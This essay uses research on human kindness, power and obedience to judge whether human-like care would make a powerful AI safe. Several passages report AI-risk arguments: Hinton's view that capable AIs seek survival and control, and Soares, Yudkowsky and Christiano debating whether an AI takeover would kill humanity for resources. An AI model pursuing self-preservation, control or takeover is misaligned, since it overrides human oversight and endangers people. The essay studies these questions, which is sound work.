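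In a 1997 study, Kochanska also found that no single method works for every child. Among fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline later had a stronger conscience. Among fearless toddlers, gentle discipline made little difference, and a secure, responsive relationship with the mother was the better predictor. These are correlations, however, and mothers also pass on genes that may affect both their parenting and the child's behaviour.

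Twin studies separate the two influences better. They estimate the effect of the shared environment, which is whatever makes children in one home alike apart from their genes. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of how kind and helpful their twins were. Shared environment explained 47% of the differences between children at age two but only 3% at age seven, while the genetic share rose from 32% to 61%. Parents could still have a large influence on how kind their children become, because twin studies measure only the effects of what differs between families. If nearly all parents teach their children to share and not to hit, the effect of that teaching won't appear in the figures, however large it is.

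Religion and politics give a better test, because families do differ in what they want. A 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center found that most American teenagers shared their parents' religious affiliation, but 43% of the parents said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 24% of the teenagers. The influence of the home also fades. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Shared environment accounted for 56% of the differences in religiousness in childhood and 18% in adulthood.

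Christopher Ojeda and Peter Hatemi (2015) found that more than half of American children either misidentify their parents' political party or reject it. But Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 families whose children were over 30, many of them adopted, and found that parents influenced their children's politics through upbringing as well as genes.

Parents do fairly well at passing on an affiliation but less well at passing on the conviction behind it. This is evidence against the view that the human case shows how to instil chosen values, although parents have far less control over a child's experience than developers have over training data, and they cannot adjust the child's reward circuits.

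### The ten-bits argument

Quintin Pope finds it hopeful that some people care much more about others than most do. Choosing the most caring person in a thousand, rather than a typical one, takes about ten bits of selection (log₂(1,000) is 9.97). Pope argues that if the mechanism behind human care were already near its limit, people would all care by about the same amount. Engineers who understood the mechanism might therefore be able to push it much further.

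Bits measure how rare a person is, not how much that person cares. If care follows a bell curve, the most caring person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. Ten more bits, to one in a million, add only about 1.7. Choosing the most caring of all eight billion people takes 33 bits and reaches about 6.3. Searching among people therefore has diminishing returns, and Pope's hope depends on changing the mechanism instead. If 1.2% of adults are psychopaths, repeatedly keeping the less caring half of the population reaches them in between six and seven halvings, so the variation that leaves room for improvement also shows how easily the process produces people who care very little.

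A more practical objection is that selecting for care requires measuring it. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with how much people really care. People who score 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on the test, roughly the top one in 1,000, will on average be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in care, roughly the top one in 16. Ten bits of selection on the test therefore produce only about four bits of selection for care.

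Selection on a poor measure can also favour the wrong people. Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, listed superficial charm among its signs. A charming person without remorse could do well on a test of how kind people seem. Employers already select people partly on how they come across. In Sanz-García and colleagues' analysis, the samples from organisations, which included managers and executives, had the highest rate of psychopathy, though that rate comes from only three studies and 668 people.

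## Do people care for beings weaker than themselves?

The owner of a lost wallet is about as powerful as the clerk who receives it, but an AI could become much more powerful than its makers. The closest human parallel is how people treat those who can't retaliate, bargain or leave, which ranges from a mother feeding her baby to slaughterhouse workers killing chickens.

### The mother and the baby

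Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". According to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he expects any smart enough AI agent to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people can't stay in charge of such a system, so they need it to care about them. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He added that most AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want us to die. If so, an AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring, but developers would still have to work out how to make it care in the first place.

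Hinton has kept returning to the idea. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes his line that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since you can fire an assistant but not your mother. She also mentions that he raised it again in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026.

A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether a doctor vaccinates it. People whom an AI cared for in this way might be safe and loved but have very little say in their own future.

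A mother's care also has causes that an AI would lack. Her baby carries half her genes, so natural selection strongly favored circuits for parenting like those Dulac's group found in mice. But Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) compared the families of American first-graders and found that couples who had adopted invested at least as much in their children as couples raising their biological children. So an individual parent's care doesn't require kinship, although adoptive parents have chosen the job and agencies have screened them. An adopted child is also still a human child, which is what the circuits evolved to respond to.

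Babies are also weak only for a time. Most parents can expect their child to become an adult who may one day look after them, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligent AI. Parents whose child has a severe disability and will never live independently are closer to the AI's position, and many of them provide care for decades with no prospect of being cared for in return. They are better evidence for Hinton's proposal than the ordinary mother he describes.

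Parental care fails too. Nancy Howell's study of the Dobe !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari, recorded six infanticides in 500 births. Among the Ache of Paraguay before they settled, Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado estimated that other members of the group killed about one boy in seven and nearly one girl in four before the age of ten, many of them orphans. Killing children is very rare in rich countries, but in 2022 American child protection agencies identified abuse or neglect in about 22 of every 1,000 infants. Our species can survive a 2% failure rate because it has billions of mothers, but developers who built a single very powerful AI mother would have only one chance.

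Boran's main criticism is that the metaphor is sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She adds that researchers dispute whether there is a maternal instinct at all. These criticisms would matter less if Hinton spoke of parents, since men care for babies too. Boran also reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that human maternal care depends on hormones and neural mechanisms that computers lack. He concludes that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that the simulation might not last once the incentives changed. His argument assumes that only those mechanisms could produce care, which nobody has shown. But his warning about changing incentives is fair for any system that behaves kindly for reasons its makers don't understand. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, objects to the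 goal itself and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted more of the proposal. The Decoder reports in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that LeCun called it a simplified version of his own plan to build AI that can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over, and they would work like an animal's instincts. Both men would hardwire care into AI, but they disagree about whether people can stay in command. Hinton wants AI to be like a mother because he thinks it won't stay subservient.

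LeCun also remarked that parental instincts extend beyond an animal's own young. Humans and many other animals protect and befriend helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

### Animals

Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the industry's trade association. Some owners pay for surgery on an elderly cat that will never do anything useful for them. People worldwide also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them chickens, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

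A typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks in a shed with thousands of others, and is bred to grow so fast that its legs often fail. In the cages still common on American egg farms, a hen has less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. The European Union banned barren cages of this kind from 2012, so concern for hens can change the law. But in a 2023 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan.

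Few meat-eaters would say they don't care whether animals suffer. Bastian and colleagues (2012) studied how people reconcile this concern with eating meat, and found that participants attributed less mental life to the animals they thought of as food. In one experiment, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less mental life to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that sympathy gives people a motive to look away from suffering. The participants seem to have gone on believing that suffering matters while coming to see the animals as less able to suffer.

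Concern for animals long predates modern farming. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts carved in stone that restricted the killing of animals and announced medical care for them. Some people in very different cultures have cared for other species, though most people in most cultures have continued to eat animals.

### Subject peoples

Slavery gave some people almost complete power over others. European and American traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the voyage. Britain was one of the largest traders until it outlawed the trade in 1807, then spent decades using its navy to stop other countries' slave trading. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that this campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. This campaign is probably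 the most expensive known case of a powerful country acting for the benefit of people who could offer it little in return.

Abolition is an imperfect example of the strong caring for the weak. When the British Parliament freed the slaves in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to their owners and nothing to the people it freed. Enslaved people also fought for themselves, most successfully in Haiti, and repeated revolts made slavery look dangerous to the governments that allowed it.

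Yudkowsky and Soares question how repeatable abolition was. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it is ahistorical to deny the role of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all have equal standing before him. They would like to think that people could have turned against slavery without such a religion, but they see little sign of it in the history. Quakers and evangelicals did lead the British movement, but Christians had also defended slavery from scripture for centuries, so the religion alone was not enough. History offers too few independent abolitions to show whether another belief could have had the same effect. Ashoka was a Buddhist, which suggests that there is more than one route to concern for weak outsiders.

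The treatment of disabled people has ranged from mass murder to legal protection. Under the Nazis, German doctors and officials killed at least 200,000 people with physical or mental disabilities, whom the regime described as a burden. Most of the world's governments have since ratified a UN convention on the rights of disabled people. Here too the weaker side applied pressure. In 1977, American activists, some in wheelchairs, occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks until the government signed rules against discrimination. Legal protection for the weak often dates from the time when they gained some power, which weakens the case that goodwill alone is enough to protect them.

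Aid to strangers abroad depends less on what the recipients can do in return. Wealthy governments gave about $212 billion in official development aid in 2024, a third of one percent of their national income. Donors often had strategic motives, and the total includes some money they spent on refugees at home, but much of the aid went to people who will never vote for the donors or trade much with them.

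Conquest is the nearest historical parallel to an AI takeover, because one side often had a large lead in technology. In what is now Namibia, German troops with machine guns defeated the Herero in 1904, drove them into the desert and cut them off from water. The Herero had rebelled, and they occupied land that settlers wanted. By 1908 perhaps 65,000 of about 80,000 Herero were dead. In Germany, socialist members of parliament condemned the campaign. The government withdrew the general's extermination order within weeks, but the killing continued in prison camps.

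### Do people stop seeing their victims as human?

One popular explanation of atrocities is dehumanisation, thinking of other people as less than human. If that explained most cruelty, care for the weak would be fairly robust, because it would fail mainly when people made this mistake about their victims.

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments that limit this explanation. Instrumental violence is harm people do to get something, such as money. Moral violence is harm they think the victim deserves. Describing strangers in dehumanising language made participants more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them for bad behaviour. Participants also dehumanised a stranger without prompting when they imagined hurting that person for money. The researchers argue that someone who wants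 to punish needs a victim who can feel pain, deserve blame and understand why they are being punished.

Florence Enock, Steven Tipper and Harriet Over doubt even milder versions of the idea, including the well-known theory that people subtly deny outsiders the emotions that only humans have, such as hope and remorse. They tested it in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (2021), which reports 13 experiments with 1,690 participants, using groups such as Muslims, criminals and opponents of vaccination. They mostly got the usual result with the usual lists of emotions, but those lists left out unkind emotions that are just as human. When they added these, participants attributed fewer kind emotions to the outsiders and more unkind ones, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. Participants disliked the outsiders but didn't see them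 as lacking human feelings.

Over and other critics make a similar point about propaganda. The Nazis compared Jews to rats, but they also called them treacherous and corrupt, and only people can be corrupt. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) analysed the language of Nazi propaganda. In the years before the Holocaust, it attributed progressively fewer human mental experiences to Jews. After the mass killing began, it more often described them as able to plan and act, as a feared enemy would be. So both sides have some support, depending on what the killers needed to believe at the time.

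The usual fear about AI is that it would harm people to get something, as farmers do with chickens. Such instrumental harm becomes easier when the victim's mind seems not to count. An AI that understood that people suffer would lack that excuse, but it might harm them anyway. The findings on moral violence are more worrying, because people can harm others while fully recognising them as human and believing they are doing right.

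### What power does to people

Experiments on power test whether people still care about others once they have control over them. In a 1972 study, David Kipnis had 28 students manage workers in a simulated business. Some could fire workers or change their pay, while the others could only use persuasion. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, rated their work lower and wanted less contact with them.

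Later psychologists mostly made people feel powerful for a few minutes, often by asking them to recall a time when they had power over someone. Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had 57 people recall being either powerful or powerless, then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of the powerful group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the powerless group. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at taking another's point of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) tried to replicate ten psychological effects at 20 universities and found no sign of a related effect from the 2006 paper. Much of the research on feeling powerful used similarly small samples, so it is weak evidence.

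Experiments that give people control over real money are more convincing. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Some options paid the leader more but shrank the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more options to choose from took more for themselves. In a second experiment, people who had scored high on an honesty test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Gaining power in this game is a small distribution shift in the sense used for AI, and the participants' values were not very robust to it.

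People may treat someone who is completely helpless better than someone with a little power. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) had people divide money with a partner who had varying power to punish a poor offer. Offers fell as that power shrank, then rose again when the partner had none. They suggest that people feel responsible for a helpless person but see someone with a little power as a weak opponent. If that holds outside the laboratory, humans would be safest with a humanlike AI if they were clearly no threat to it. Unlike a baby, though, people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, so they might still seem a threat.

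### Would a little kindness be enough?

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives that possibility as one reason an AI indifferent to people would kill them. Another is that it would want the energy in sunlight and living things. He answers the objection that people haven't killed off the cows by saying that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their parts into something more useful, and that horse numbers collapsed when cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million by 1960. The horses that remain are there mostly because some people like horses. Soares would be content with an AI that liked people in that way, but he thinks making one is most of the alignment problem.

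Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that even a very slight preference for people's survival would be enough for an AI to spare them. He guesses that it could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, since it would have the rest of the universe to use. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks people would give well over a millionth of their resources to protect whatever weak beings happen to exist. Official aid alone is about 0.2% of world output, or 2,000 times that share, though it goes to other humans. For other species, the best evidence may be that governments have placed about 17% of the world's land under some form of protection.

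Christiano does not find this very reassuring. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another or kill people while seizing power. But he argues that pessimists have no good reason to be almost certain of extinction. Humans are the only smart minds anyone can examine, and they have some of this kindness, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less.

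Yudkowsky answers, in the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that someone won't necessarily give something up just because it is a tiny share of what they have. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, is about $77, and he won't send you $77 if you ask. That is true, but in 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, roughly a tenth of a percent of such a fortune. This suggests that a powerful mind may well have some generosity but direct it at something other than us.

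Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human kindness had particular causes. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and that they winced when someone else dropped a rock on a toe because this modeling was not fully separate from their own feelings. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another of the book's supplements, they add that it plausibly mattered that our ancestors lived in tribes and had limited ability to deceive one another or track who was related to whom.

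Christiano used a similar list of causes to argue against Yudkowsky. He argued that if many separate things each made humans a little kinder, another kind of mind probably has its own list of things that do the same. The disagreement depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 50% chance of arising in some other mind. If kindness needs all ten, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If any one is enough for a trace of kindness, the chance is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The evidence from biology is mixed. Prairie voles still form bonds without working oxytocin receptors, so that system has backups. But psychopathy suggests that weakening one component can remove most concern for others while leaving intelligence intact. The calculation also assumes that the causes that matter in an AI resemble those that matter in animals.

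The other reply to Christiano is that slight care may not be care of the right kind. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ways an AI could care about people getting what they want and still produce bad outcomes. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. They also point out that people who love nature would probably change it if they could, for instance by removing the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them first.

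Christiano made most of his argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, a 2023 essay by Soares. He replied that ordinary kindness includes asking, and that normal people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. Soares thought that humans with great power over young aliens would sooner teach them the meaning of friendship than satisfy their existing wishes. Another commenter, who would spend a large part of his own money to end factory farming, wrote that he would still not mind a future without chickens.

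There is some historical support for Soares's view. Over more than a century, Canada's government and churches took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their homes and put them in residential schools, where many suffered abuse and thousands died. The people who ran the schools often said, and some surely believed, that they were helping. They did not ask the families what they wanted, or they ignored the answer. The government apologised in 2008, after survivors had sued. People treat pets in a similar but gentler way. Owners love their pets, but they also neuter them and breed some of them into shapes that make it hard to breathe.

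But these examples also count a little against the view that slight care is almost worthless, because most pets live well. Soares said the exchange had made him think it more likely that an unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

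## How much does moral behaviour change with the situation?

Power is only one of the circumstances that can change how people treat one another. Psychologists have also studied haste, orders, the presence of other people and assigned roles. Several of their experiments seem to show that a trivial change in circumstances affects behaviour more than any lasting trait does. Situationism is the view that circumstances explain moral behaviour better than broad character traits do. Its best-known evidence comes from a handful of experiments, some of which have held up much better than others in later research.

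A situation can change how well people behave on average, or it can change which people behave best. An unguarded till might double theft among a shop's staff while the same people remain the most and the least honest. Moving the staff to a different shop might leave total theft unchanged but change who steals. The oldest research in this tradition measured changes in who behaves best, and most later experiments measured changes in the average.

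### Children who cheated on one test but not another

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody could tell. In one test, children marked their own papers from an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. In others, they reported their own athletic scores or handled puzzles that contained coins. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) found that a child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlation between different kinds of test averaged about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits specific to particular situations.

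The habits were stable over time. Copying from an answer key correlated 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test about six months later. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found that one common factor accounted for roughly 35 to 43% of the variation in a selection of the tests. So the children also had a weak general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

### From single acts to averages

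A correlation of 0.23 between single acts is compatible with strong consistency over many acts. Suppose that each act reflects a general tendency, which the child carries everywhere, plus whatever affected that child on that occasion. If acts correlate at *r*, the tendency accounts for a share *r* of the differences between children on any one act, and the occasion accounts for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* acts leaves the tendency untouched but shrinks the occasion's part to (1 − *r*)/*k*, because good and bad occasions tend to cancel out. The correlation between the average of *k* acts and the average of *k* other acts is therefore

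r(k) = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. With *r* = 0.23 and 20 acts, it gives 20 × 0.23 / (1 + 19 × 0.23) = 4.6 / 5.37, or 0.86. The last column below applies this result to two children picked at random, assuming honesty scores follow a bell curve.

| Acts in each average | Correlation between the two averages | Chance that the child who was more honest in one set is also more honest in the other |
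|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 89% |

Hartshorne and May also gave children five tests of generosity and helpfulness. Philippe Rushton and colleagues pointed out in 1983 that any one of these tests correlated only about 0.20 with another, but the five together correlated 0.61 with a child's reputation for kindness among teachers and classmates.

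Averaging a child's past acts helps much more in predicting the average of future acts than in predicting a single act. Even a perfect measure of a child's past honesty would correlate with the child's next act at only √0.23, or 0.48, and would leave 77% of the variation in that act unexplained. These estimates also assume that the future acts come from the same range of situations as the past ones. Twenty tests in ordinary classrooms may predict the results of twenty more such tests very well but predict little about how the child would behave in a war.

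William Fleeson studied the same pattern in adults by asking people several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had acted in the past hour. He reported in 2001 that the typical person routinely showed nearly every level of every trait, so even people who were kind on average had curt hours. One person's behaviour varied from hour to hour at least as much as people's averages differed from one another. But each person's average, and the amount they varied around it, stayed almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to the next. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable average and spread. His participants described their own behaviour, mostly in undemanding situations, so the findings are better evidence about everyday manners than about how people respond to moral tests.

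### A dime in a phone booth

In a 1972 study, Alice Isen and Paula Levin watched 41 people use payphones in shopping centres, after leaving a dime in the coin return for some of them. As each caller came out, a woman walking past dropped a folder of papers. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), a follow-up by other researchers, reports that 88% of those who had found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of those who had not. That was 14 of 16 people and one of 25.

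An effect as large as the one in the dime experiment should be easy to replicate. In 1974 Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the experiment and found no relationship between finding a dime and helping. Levin and Isen then reported a second version, in which callers who found a dime were more likely to post an apparently lost letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* lists only one replication of the letter experiment, by James Weyant and Russell Clark, which also failed to find the effect. Good moods may still make people somewhat more helpful, since many other studies have found such an effect. But the dime experiment is poor evidence that finding ten cents can raise the share of people who help from almost none to almost all.

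### Seminarians in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973) based the experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass a wounded man and an outsider stops to help. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk, either about the parable or about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, that he should go straight over, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

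Among the 40 students whose results counted, five of the eight with time to spare offered some help (63%), as did ten of the 22 who were on time (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The correlation between hurrying and helping was −0.37. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop, but among the 16 who helped, those with more orthodox beliefs tended to insist on helping after the man had said he was fine.

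The paper's famous finding that the sermon topic made no difference is its weakest. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with 40 people would detect a true difference that large only about a third of the time. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data were, if anything, evidence that the parable increased helping.

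The effect of hurrying is more believable, although Darley and Batson doubted that it showed callousness. Some students told them that they had not recognised that somebody needed help. Others arrived looking anxious, and seemed torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter waiting for them. Batson and colleagues tested the second explanation in 1978 by telling some students that their data were essential and others that their data were not. Among those told their data were essential, 10% of the hurried and 50% of the unhurried students helped a man in distress. Among the others, 70% and 80% did. That experiment also had only 40 participants, but it suggests that hurry matters mainly when someone is depending on the person to be on time. A student who hurries past a stranger to keep an appointment may feel both obligations and choose badly between them.

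### Bystanders

Bibb Latané and John Darley began their work after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers claimed that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. Later reporting showed that the story was badly exaggerated, but it prompted good experiments. In a 1968 experiment, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one voice, which was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62% of those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of those who thought four others were.

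These figures give each bystander's chance of helping, but the victim needs only one bystander to help. Suppose that every listener had been a real student and that each decided independently because they couldn't see one another. The victim's chance of help would then be 85% with one bystander, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). It would hardly change with the size of the group, even though each person became far less likely to act.

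Bystanders who can see one another influence one another, and this can make each of them less likely to help. When Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those sitting with two strangers who had been told to ignore it. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined the experiments done since then, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that on average the presence of others made each person less likely to help by about a third of a standard deviation. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, which describes that analysis, the effect does not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make a person more likely to step in.

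Security cameras have since let researchers watch real emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, and at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. Someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, which reviews this study and later ones, reports that people who intervene rarely become victims themselves, and that larger and better coordinated groups are better at calming conflicts.

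The two kinds of study are more compatible than their reputations suggest. If each of sixteen onlookers independently has only a 14% chance of intervening in a conflict, at least one will intervene 91% of the time, since 1 − 0.86¹⁶ is 0.91. The footage is therefore good evidence that victims usually get help in public, but not that a typical onlooker helps. Philpot's team also counted mild interventions, such as a calming gesture, and interventions can fail. George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020 even though onlookers pleaded with the police officers who were holding him down.

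### Milgram's shocks

Stanley Milgram recruited men around New Haven, Connecticut, in 1961 for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to act as "teacher" and give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter was supposed to urge him on with four set phrases. Milgram's first paper, in 1963, reported that 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

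*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 conditions of Milgram's obedience experiments, with 740 participants, using his original data sheets. Overall, 43.6% of participants continued to the maximum shock, but the share varied greatly between conditions.

| Condition | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
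| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant must hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

When Haslam and colleagues analysed all the conditions of Milgram's experiments together, eight features independently affected obedience. The strongest was whether the experimenter told people to increase the shocks. The prestige of the setting, which many textbooks emphasise, made no clear difference. In a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants still obeyed.

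Ethics committees would no longer approve Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his version at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Of 70 adults screened for vulnerability, 70% were ready to continue, against 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's comparable condition. In Milgram's experiments, 79% of people who passed that point went on to the maximum of 450 volts. At the same rate, about 55% of Burger's volunteers would have done so. This estimate assumes that people behave now as they did in 1961, which is part of what a replication should test.

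### Did Milgram's participants believe it?

Gina Perry, a historian who worked through Milgram's archive, has raised the most damaging doubts about his experiments. Recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set phrases, so some participants faced more pressure than Milgram reported. Perry also found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how far participants had believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Augustine Brannigan and colleagues report that in 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed the shocks were real gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) quotes Perry as saying that believers were two and a half times more likely to refuse, and that empathy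 was the dominant reaction.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris replied in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They argue that the great majority of participants said they had believed the set-up, that those who obeyed and those who disobeyed believed it about equally, and that nobody would have sweated and trembled over shocks they thought were fake. They also count 20 replications of varying fidelity from around the world.

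A table in Milgram's 1974 book shows why both sides can cite the same questionnaires. Of the people who had refused, 63% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and 23% had thought they probably were. Among the obedient, the figures were 48% and 26%. So about three-quarters of the obedient thought they were probably hurting someone, though saying the two groups believed this "about equally" overstates the similarity. The table also implies that 62% of the full believers refused, compared with 48% of everyone else, a smaller gap than "two and a half times" suggests. Most importantly, about 38% of the full believers still went to 450 volts, averaged over all conditions.

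Participants gave all these answers afterwards, when those who had obeyed had good reason to remember having doubts. The same problem affects the interviews Milgram's staff held straight after each session. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, and The Psychologist reports that 72% of the obedient participants said at some point that the learner hadn't really been harmed.

Experiments with real shocks avoid the question of whether participants believed the shocks were real. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar writes that only 27 of about 800 volunteers, or 3.3%, disobeyed when she ordered them to shock another person. But her shocks were much milder than Milgram's fake ones, and the recipients had agreed to them, so obeying her was easier to justify.

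Researchers still disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter's will. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 paper, lists other explanations, including the social awkwardness of defying an authority, surprise, and the habit of continuing what one has started. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his science. They point to the last of the experimenter's four set phrases, "You have no other choice, you must go on," which was the only one that was plainly an order. When Burger checked his recordings, he found that nobody had continued after hearing it. But people heard that phrase only after refusing three times, so they were probably close to stopping anyway.

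*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), one of the harsher recent reviews, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance, then selectively reported the results as a verdict on human nature. But it grants that the studies have merit in showing that situations influence behaviour.

### The Stanford prison

In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be prisoners or guards in a mock prison in the basement of Stanford's psychology department. He planned to run it for two weeks but ended it after six days, because some guards had become abusive and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo argued that the role and the setting had corrupted ordinary people without any instruction to be cruel.

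Thibault Le Texier's 2019 article *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* used the experiment's archive and interviews with participants to show that the staff had given the guards a schedule and ideas for humiliating the prisoners, and had told them what result the experiment needed. Perry (2025), in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, writes that Le Texier's book on the experiment documents how the staff coached guards to dehumanise their prisoners. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and a colleague conclude from the experiment's tapes that merely giving people the role of guard did not make them cruel. On one recording, the student who acted as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher.

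Even without the coaching, the study could not have supported Zimbardo's claim. It had no comparison group of guards who worked under different conditions, and by Zimbardo's own account only about a third of the guards were cruel. In 2001 Reicher and Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC without coaching the guards. The guards were uneasy about their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. The Stanford study is at most an uncontrolled example of people following the encouragement of those in charge, and Milgram's experiments are much better evidence of that.

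### The size of the effects

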